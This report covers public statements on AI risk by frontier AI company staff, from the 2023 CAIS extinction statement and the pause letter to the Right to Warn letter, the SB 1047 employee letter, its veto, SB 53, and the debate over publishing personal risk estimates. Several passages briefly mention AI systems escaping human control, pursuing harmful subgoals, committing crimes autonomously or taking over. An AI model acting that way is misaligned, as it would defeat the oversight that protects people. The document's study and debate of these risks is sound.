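# Joint public statements on AI risk by staff of frontier AI companies: the 2023 extinction statement and the 2024 SB 1047 letter

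## What did AI company leaders and staff say together in May 2023?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on the danger that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with dozens of their staff and some 300 academics and public figures. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

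A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. In 2023 the usual examples were OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta (the owner of Facebook). Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. It is narrower than the risk of catastrophe, which also covers disasters that most people would survive.

People in the field often express their worry as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe or extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, connect the term with a survey of machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Such numbers are hard to compare because people have different events and time spans in mind.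 The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists two remarks by Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI. He told US senators in 2023 that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, and in 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent, which could cover much besides extinction.

Musk's remarks are individual disclosure, a named person's public account of their own beliefs, with or without a number. A joint statement is one text that many people sign, so it shows only what all of them were willing to sign. If organisers want a hesitant person to sign, they have to choose wording that person can accept, and everyone else signs the same words even if they believe something stronger.

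### The sentence

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It appears on a web page between a short preamble and the list of signers.

The phrase "mitigating the risk" presupposes that a risk exists but doesn't specify its size, so people who put the chance of extinction at one in two and people who put it at one in a thousand can both sign. The philosopher Huw Price, who signed, later argued in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species, he used the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. He added that the probabilities people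 actually claim for AI are far from tiny. Still, his argument could give even someone who thinks extinction very unlikely a reason to sign, and critics have since objected that the statement hides how worried its signers are.

The boldest part of the statement is the phrase "of extinction". CAIS could have written "catastrophe", which would have been easier to sign. By signing the stronger wording, three chief executives publicly agreed that human extinction was a real enough prospect to plan against, though they did not say when it might happen.

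The phrase "from AI" does not specify how AI might cause extinction. The German broadcaster DW pointed out in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the text did not specify what the risks were, how severe the signers thought they were, how to reduce them or who should do it. CAIS and some of the signers had more detailed views. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to found modern AI, had recently described four routes to disaster: a malicious person could instruct an AI to do harm, its makers could specify its goal badly, it could adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a harmless goal, or competition between AIs could favour selfish ones, as evolution does among animals. Signers who feared different routes could sign the same sentence without agreeing about what to prevent.

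The signers gave reducing the risk from AI the same kind of priority as reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They did not claim that the dangers were equally likely, and they wrote "a" global priority, which leaves room for others. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) itself was less careful and made stronger claims than the signers had endorsed. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had a headline in which scientists warned of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction".

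CAIS kept the text short on purpose. Hendrycks told the New York Times that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies, and that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

### Why publish it at all?

CAIS wrote in the preamble that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that the statement should help them do so. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously.

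Common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose eight of the ten researchers on a team at an AI company worry that systems like theirs could one day kill everyone. None of the eight mentions it at work, because each expects the others to find it odd and takes their silence as confirmation. If a manager runs an anonymous poll and privately tells each of the ten that eight are worried, they all know the fact, but none knows whether the others were told, so the subject still feels risky to raise. If the eight instead sign a public page, each can see the names and knows that their colleagues can too. A worried researcher can then bring it up at lunch without first finding out who is safe to talk to.

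Hendrycks thought something similar was happening in the AI field. He told Roose that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", while many voiced such concerns in private, and he described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. This is the organiser's own account, but Geoffrey Hinton's prominent case supports it. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers.

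### Who signed, and who did not

Roose counted more than 350 signers on the day of release. A copy of the Center for AI Safety page from the following day lists about 375 names. The following breakdown of signers from the AI companies and their largest backers uses the employer next to each name and includes people who also held a university post.

| Company | Signers | Among them |
|---|---|---|
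| Google DeepMind | 33 | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder) |
| OpenAI | 15 | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) |
| Anthropic | 10 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Google outside DeepMind | 5 | James Manyika (senior vice president) |
| Microsoft | 2 | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer) |
| Meta | 0 | |

That makes 65 people, about one in six signers of the CAIS statement. Adam D'Angelo, then on OpenAI's board, also signed. Most of the rest were academics, including physicists, philosophers, law professors and climate researchers as well as computer scientists. The list also includes a former president of Estonia and the singer Grimes.

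Worry about extinction evidently extended beyond the companies' safety teams. Several of the company employees who signed worked on safety, such as Jan Leike, who led the alignment team at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend). Others built or sold the models. At Anthropic, Nicholas Joseph led pretraining, the stage of training that takes most of the computing power, and Tris Warkentin was a director of product management at Google DeepMind.

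The list of signatories doesn't show how common this view was among staff. According to Roose, CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known experts, and it then reached several of the labs, where some employees signed. Nobody polled the workforce. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious, or never seen the text. The decision to sign was also unusually easy for staff at these three companies, because it meant agreeing with their boss.

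CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The list has kept growing. A 2024 copy of the page includes a form where people sign up with a work email address and receive a verification message at that address.

The press release pointed out the one large gap among the signatories, the leaders of Meta. Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research, did not sign, although Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with him, did. Time reported that no Meta employees had signed and that LeCun had already dismissed warnings of existential risk. The Future of Life Institute quotes him in 2024 still calling such concerns "complete B.S.", and judges that he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the strongest case against them of any leaders at the major companies. At least one Meta employee, research scientist Felix Juefei Xu, signed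 later, and his name is on the 2024 copy. Two co-founders of xAI also joined the list after its release.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had gone much further. It asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. According to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio and other experts, and it contained six further proposals on governance. The institute hoped that competing companies would use the pause to agree on safer ways to proceed. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

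They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and, as Fortune (2023) reported, the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". A Fortune columnist remarked that the 22-word May statement hardly has more nuance, but it drops the call for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, thought the lack of detail was a big part of the statement's appeal to Altman and Amodei, because it didn't restrict what their companies could do in future.

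Bengio, Mostaque and Leahy signed both the March letter calling for a pause and the May statement. The three leading chief executives signed only the May statement, which did not commit them to anything. In March they had probably objected to the pause rather than to the fear behind it.

The two organisers also handled signatures differently. The March letter leaked onto social media before its launch, and people added false signatures, some maliciously. The institute then had to tighten its checks.

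### Three objections

Some critics took the statement for advertising, because warning that a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had made this argument in March, two months before the statement. He wrote that for someone in Altman's position, "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". His paper repeated the line in its report on the statement, *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023). The list of signers counts against this explanation, since about five in six worked for none of the companies in the table. Merchant's point does apply to the executives, whose names made the statement news, but a motive to exaggerate does not show that they exaggerated. Altman had written about his fear of machine intelligence in 2015, years before OpenAI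 sold a chatbot.

Some critics also suspected that the executives wanted rules that they could afford to follow and smaller rivals could not. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and wondered whether the talk of danger was connected with the executives' calls for regulation. Altman had told the Senate two weeks before the statement that the risks warranted government intervention, and he supported licences for the makers of the largest models. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) wrote in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a rebuttal published on the day of the statement, that industry leaders were proposing measures that would "further cement their power". A reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter that carried the essay, asked whether government oversight would instead limit the companies' power. Another reader answered that a licence can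 also be a burden that keeps competitors out.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, made the charge most bluntly. His first response, *Existential Risk?*, came a week after the release and was mild. He respected many of the signers and wanted a conversation about realistic risks. By October 2023, Business Insider reported, he was accusing the biggest technology companies of spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" in the hope of strict regulation. Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, which does not fit a conspiracy of big companies. LeCun then sided with Ng but made a subtler argument, also quoted by Business Insider, that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research and open-source models. Hinton's departure from Google does not answer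 this argument, because a sincere warning can still help established companies.

In May 2025, Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. This fits poorly with the suspicion that he had supported licensing to keep out competitors, since a company with that motive would have had reason to keep asking for it. The reversal does suggest that his support for regulation in 2023 was not firm, and the extinction statement he signed that May did not commit him to any.

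The most common complaint was that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does. The linguist Emily Bender wrote the day the statement came out that people should worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. An editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint a few weeks later, and Price's essay is a reply to it. Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'"

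Unlike the other two objections, this one can be tested. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which stayed higher than concern about existential catastrophe throughout. The one sign of a drop came in the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger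 third experiment found no such drop.

That is decent evidence that ordinary readers were not distracted. But the experiments measured opinion right after people read a few headlines, and the critics were at least as concerned about where legislators spend their time and where funders spend their money.

Seth Lazar and his co-authors had a different complaint, about remedies. According to a summary by Lazar's research group, MINT Lab, they argued in their essay that the danger comes from the people in a position to control AI, and that the best protection against extinction is research that reduces the better-understood risks of existing systems. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accepted part of this within days. In its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, it argued that different risks share solutions. It also backed a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, to make developers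 legally liable for the harm their systems cause, though the sentence the chief executives had signed did not include any such proposal.

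## What did the September 2024 letter on SB 1047 add?

In May 2023 OpenAI employees could sign the CAIS statement alongside Sam Altman, but fifteen months later, employees who wanted California to adopt an AI safety law had to contradict him in public. They also had more reason to be nervous, because by then they knew how the company had treated people who left.

### The price of speaking out

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) that they had been threatened with the loss of "millions of dollars". After the Vox report, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former staff they would keep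 their equity.

How freely people could disagree with their company depended largely on what they had been asked to sign. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI, supported SB 1047, which the company opposed. He wrote in *In Support of SB 1047* that OpenAI had no power over him as long as he didn't share its confidential information, because it had never offered him equity or a non-disparagement agreement.

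In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. They described risks that ran from misinformation to a loss of control over AI systems that could end in human extinction, and argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies for four commitments:

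1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would create a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public if they protect trade secrets.
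4. They would not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers explained that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough for them because it deals with illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. California's general statute, for example, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information "discloses a violation of a law", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. An engineer who thought that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon might have no violation to report, since no law forbade the company to release it. A 2022 state law, the Silenced No More Act, lets workers talk about discrimination and harassment even if they have signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it does not cover concerns about a dangerous model.

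Soon after the Right to Warn letter appeared, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at the start of its analysis of SB 1047 and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the companies' "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks. Legislators also widened the bill's whistleblower clause shortly after the letter and the Vox report, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

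### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the next generation of the largest systems. It also applied to versions of those models fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill covered any developer that did business in California, wherever its headquarters were.

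The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included crimes that an AI committed autonomously, if they did harm on the same scale, and other harms of comparable severity.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol and ensure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke these rules. Aaronson, a supporter, thought the liability provision mostly restated existing law, since a court could presumably already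 hold a company responsible if it skipped reasonable precautions and its AI caused a catastrophe.

The whistleblower clause filled the gap that the Right to Warn signers had complained about. According to Lawfare's summary, employees could go to the attorney general or the labor commissioner if they had reasonable cause to believe that the developer was breaking certain requirements or that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee reporting such a risk would not have needed to point to any broken law.

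The hardest technical dispute was over modified models. If someone spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model, the original developer stayed responsible for the result. Nick Moran, commenting on Aaronson's post, objected that no developer could test for every change strangers might make. He argued that the rule would in effect outlaw releasing a large model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run or alter it. Aaronson replied that fine-tuning can trivially remove a model's safeguards, and that if a developer knew its model could help start a pandemic without them, he wanted the law to discourage release. The dispute mattered most to Meta, which gave away its models' weights.

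### Where the companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Elon Musk of xAI supported it, according to *SB 1047*, Astral Codex Ten's history of the fight from the supporters' side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued in a letter to Wiener that federal policy would serve innovation better than "a patchwork of state laws", Digital Trends reported. Musk called the decision "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill.

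Anthropic's position on the bill changed during the summer. The company asked for changes, and in August Wiener amended the bill, partly in response. The new version dropped a proposed state regulator and replaced the criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one, according to Fortune (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain of this and parts of the bill still seemed concerning or ambiguous to him.

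Saunders and Kokotajlo answered OpenAI on 23 August. They wrote that they had joined the company to make its systems safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them safely and honestly. They said OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They argued that the company had already voluntarily promised most of what SB 1047 required, to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, so the main difference was that California could enforce those promises. They also contrasted Altman's testimony to Congress in favour of regulation with his opposition "when actual regulation is on the table".

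They had a practical answer to the claim that regulation belongs in Washington. Congress showed no sign of acting, and if it ever did, it could override California's law. This is a good reply to that claim, but a weaker one to a company that expects Congress to do nothing and fears a different law in every state.

### The letter of 9 September

By the time the employees' letter appeared, both houses had passed the bill, the Assembly by 48 votes to 16. Newsom had until the end of the month to sign or veto it, and the signers asked him to sign it.

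Axios published the letter's main claims in *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. The signers believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They also wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test whether their models can cause severe harm and to adopt reasonable safeguards.

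The claim about feasibility was the more useful of the two to a governor. Many outsiders had already told Newsom that AI was dangerous, and OpenAI was telling him that the bill would slow innovation. People who build and test these models are unusually well placed to judge whether a company can run the tests without stopping its other work. The signers published no cost estimate, however, so Newsom had to take their word for it, as he did OpenAI's.

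The passages that Axios published do not mention extinction, and people could support the bill without believing in that risk. Aaronson pointed out that a supporter need not be mainly worried about AI that rapidly improves itself beyond human control. He thought the bill might look to people with that fear like "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". Like the CAIS statement, the letter could attract people with very different levels of worry. Critics later charged that the whole campaign for the bill had avoided the subject of extinction.

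### Who signed it

The letter had 113 signers at publication, and Axios reported about 120. According to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, the San Francisco Standard counted 37 who then worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The others included former employees of those companies, people at companies that had come to accept the bill, and some who withheld their names.

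Several signers were senior, including Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI. Jan Leike, who had signed the CAIS statement as an OpenAI team leader, had since quit, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Geoffrey Hinton signed as a former Google employee, and Saunders and Kokotajlo signed too. None of these people was defying a current employer, because Olah and Keele worked for companies whose chief executives leaned towards the bill, and the rest had left the companies that opposed it.

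The new information in the list therefore comes from the 37. Unlike the company staff who signed the CAIS statement, they were publicly disagreeing with their bosses, which suggests that support for safety rules inside these companies did not depend on the chief executive's approval. Meta's three signers are especially striking because the company was absent from the 2023 statement when it came out. Still, 37 people are a tiny fraction of the staff at the three companies. As in 2023, nobody polled the rest, and their silence was harder to interpret this time because employees who agreed with the letter had a clear reason to keep quiet.

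| | CAIS statement, May 2023 | SB 1047 letter, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk named | Human extinction, with no cause given | "Severe risks", with biological weapons and cyberattacks as the reported examples |
| Policy demanded | None | The governor's signature on a particular bill |
| Conflict with the employer | None at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, whose chief executives signed | Open disagreement for 37 signers; little or none at Anthropic and xAI |
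| Cost of signing | Low for most company staff | A possible risk to career for the 37; low for most others |

The 2024 signers asked for a law that their employers could lose money over, but they described milder dangers than the 2023 signers had.

It is difficult to establish whether the 2024 signers faced retaliation. Tech.co speculated that those at OpenAI might face Altman's anger, but it reported no dismissals or other reprisals. Its article came out within days of the letter, too early to record most forms of punishment, and outsiders would rarely hear about a missed promotion or a worse relationship with a manager. The anonymous signatures are better evidence that some signers feared retaliation than that any occurred. The bill would not have removed that fear. As Saunders and Kokotajlo noted, its whistleblower clause protected only disclosures to government officials, so it would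 not have covered a public letter.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that didn't cover them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

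Newsom did not mention the employees or dispute what they had said. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve". He objected to the bill's choice of which models to regulate. The signers had said that the risks were serious and that companies could test for them, but the passages of their letter that Axios published contained no argument about which models to regulate.

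Wiener replied that the governor's criticisms conflicted, since he faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, blamed the influence of a rich industry. The bill also had opponents outside the industry, including two members of Newsom's own party: Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco.

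The letter was a small part of the campaign for the bill. The statement on the veto by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists more than 120 employees of frontier companies among its supporters, alongside more than 70 academic researchers, more than 180 artists and several unions. Over 4,000 people had also phoned the governor's office that month. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement in 2023.

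### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The experts recommended stronger protection for whistleblowers because, in a passage quoted in Encode's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025), actions that clearly pose a risk and break company policy "may not violate any existing laws". The Right to Warn signers had written almost exactly the same thing a year earlier.

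Wiener took up the recommendations in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report evidence of catastrophic risk to the authorities, whether or not the company has broken another law. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models.

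The whistleblower rules meet part of what the Right to Warn signers wanted. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, which resembles the second commitment. But the rules protect only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices a danger may not be covered. The rules also do not give anyone the right to take confidential information to the public after other channels fail, which was the fourth and most ambitious commitment.

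Little of this can be credited to the September letter. Its signers published it after the legislature had settled the wording of SB 1047, so they could not have shaped the whistleblower clause, and they failed to persuade the governor to sign the bill. Their support may have helped persuade Newsom that the subject needed another attempt, but he had many other reasons to think so, including the large majorities in both houses. The influence of the Right to Warn letter is easier to trace, because legislators quoted it while revising the bill. In December 2025, when Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, a coalition of organisations and individuals cited that letter's 13 signers in Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) as evidence that insiders need the protections states had begun to give them.

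## Is signing enough, or should staff also publish their own estimates?

Whistleblower laws such as SB 53 protect employees who report a danger to the authorities. Some people who fear extinction from AI think company staff who share that fear owe the public more than such reports and a signature on a joint statement. They want each of these employees to say publicly how large they think the risk is and what they would like done about it.

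### Three signers and their numbers

At a hypothetical AI company, an engineer puts the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 2 percent, a safety researcher at 15 percent and a product manager at 60 percent. All three could honestly sign the CAIS statement, because even a 2 percent chance of everyone dying is a lot.

A reader who sees only the three names learns that each signer thinks the risk deserves the kind of attention governments give to pandemics and nuclear war, but not how the engineer's view differs from the manager's. If the three also publish their estimates, the reader can see that the median is 15 percent and the mean is about 26 percent. The manager alone pulls the mean up. If she raised her estimate from 60 to 90 percent, the mean would rise to about 36 percent and the median wouldn't change. The spread is probably more useful than either average, since the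 engineer may want better testing while the manager may want her own company shut down.

A colleague who would put the risk at 30 percent might not sign because she finds the statement too weak to bother signing. Outsiders couldn't distinguish her from a colleague who didn't sign because he thinks the whole idea is silly.

Real signers of the CAIS statement differ in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed it and puts the odds of extinction only at "not zero". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

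### How numbers mislead

Amodei's and Hinton's figures describe different events. Amodei's is higher, but it covers things going "really, really badly," which could include a dictatorship that relies on AI or an engineered plague that most people survive. His estimate for extinction alone might be well below Hinton's. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists both figures under the heading of p(doom).

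Estimates that cover different time spans are just as hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction above 10 percent within the next decade. If the risk were exactly 10 percent in every decade, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54 percent. The risk is unlikely to be that constant, but the calculation shows how two people with identical beliefs could publish figures that differ by a factor of five.

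The estimates are also imprecise. Axios reported that Hinton told CNN anybody who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess" based on a gut feeling. Inside an AI company, 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster, as Axios put it. The outsiders' reaction is reasonable, because 10 percent is a million times the aviation accident rate that Huw Price used as a crude upper limit for acceptable risk. The guess could be a thousand times too high and still be alarming.

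People's risk estimates also don't determine which policies they support. In a 2025 online debate about whether staff should speak out, one OpenAI employee thought the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were "tiny" and opposed a general pause, but would still happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another participant, whose p(doom) was not very high, supported a ban because they thought even a lower probability could be unacceptable.

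### The case for saying more

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, thinks the main problem is timidity. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people to say what they believe "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners pick up on social cues, so a speaker who seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone teaches them that the belief is shameful.

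He thought that many people motivated by fear of extinction talk to officials about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, because they expect it to be better received. He considered this a grave mistake because it uses up the meeting, confuses officials who are trying to understand the situation, and can seem insincere to them. In the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he gave examples of blunter statements, including "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He also suggested that company staff could say that nobody should be allowed to race towards superintelligence, that they were building it because they expected to do it better than the next person, and that ideally every AI company would be shut down.

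Soares's evidence came largely from his own meetings. He wrote that after a dinner in Washington in late 2024, the other guests told him they were surprised at how well plain speaking had worked. Their reaction is some evidence, since they had expected it to fail, but Soares is an advocate choosing his own examples.

Soares made the same criticism of SB 1047. The bill targeted "critical harms" without describing a looming threat of extinction, and he thought it implied that companies could deal with the danger by filing annual safety reports. By his account, politicians such as Ted Cruz and JD Vance saw the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal young industry and turned against it.

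In a 2025 post, Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau argued that AI company employees who think the race between companies is unacceptably likely to end in extinction or human disempowerment, and who would prefer a ban, should say so publicly. They wrote that staff with influence should also press their company to let colleagues speak without retaliation, and should tell the public if it refuses. They asked outsiders to praise those who join an AI company and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of those who join and stay silent.

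Bagiński and Buteau base their argument on common knowledge. They compared the situation to a hunt in which anyone can catch a rabbit alone but catching a stag takes the whole party. A hunter who would rather have the stag still goes after rabbits until he knows that the others will join him. A researcher who would like every company to stop may likewise keep building because colleagues haven't said that they want to stop too. Bagiński and Buteau asked staff to say that they would support an agreement to halt everybody, which they could do without resigning or competing any less hard.

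One of the two later praised the CAIS statement as a short text with a list of names that still helps convince officials that the fear is not fringe. But some politicians who accept the danger then ask whether the experts support stopping, which the CAIS statement doesn't address and a new open letter could. On this view, the problem with the 2023 text is its content, because it expressed a fear but no preference about what to do, and a bolder joint statement would achieve much of what individual disclosure is supposed to achieve.

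Leahy and Gabe go furthest, arguing that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, whatever their intentions. By that test, the engineer in the example does nothing wrong, but the product manager is lying if she signs the CAIS statement, says nothing else, and knows that most readers will think she sees extinction as a remote possibility.

### The case against a duty

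A critic of Soares answered that a more restrictive SB 1047 would have been easier to attack and would have attracted fewer supporters. The companies and investors that lobbied against the bill would have been unlikely to switch sides. Soares replied that he had wanted a different bill, one openly aimed at a danger that scientists and industry leaders had described. He recalled saying at the time that this would make the bill less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that his memory might be hindsight. The two roughly agreed about the votes but disagreed about whether a candid bill that failed would have been worth more than a cautious one that might have passed. The critic thought SB 1047 as written would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover.

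A blunt statement can also be less honest than a qualified one. Another participant in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argued that someone who puts the probability of doom at 25 percent sees many possible futures that a movement to stop AI would make worse. Such a person can't truthfully say "this is ridiculous and should stop" without adding what kind of stop they mean. The participant compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and were right about the regime but wrong about what would follow.

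Many staff don't want a ban, or don't want one yet. One person who had signed both the 2023 pause letter and a letter on SB 1047 had come to think that the call for a pause was premature. They thought it would be better to pause later, when there was stronger evidence of AI misbehaving and AI systems could help with safety research, and that calling for a pause too early may use up the political will for it. Others worried that if outsiders reward staff for alarming statements and distrust those who make none, some staff will say more than they believe, and the statements will become worthless as evidence.

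There is also a case for staff discussing recorded incidents instead of personal probabilities, because outsiders can investigate an incident but not a gut feeling. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) called a set of individual warnings that September "impossible to validate or appraise", though it urged readers to take them seriously. The security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* argue that incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

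### Nanda against Soares

The fullest argument about what staff should do was between Soares and Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, in the comments on Bagiński and Buteau's post. Nanda declined to do what the post asked. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and likely to be badly carried out, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every other plan would fail. He expected that if he publicly called for a ban, it would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or annoy people at his company and reduce his influence there. He asked readers who suspected corruption to remember that he might just disagree.

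Soares answered that officials were confused about whether the danger was real, partly because the people closest to it never said the world would be better off without the race. He wrote that keeping quiet to preserve one's influence was "not necessarily wrong" but seemed sketchy. If everyone at the companies reasons this way, governments that look to them for a warning won't get one.

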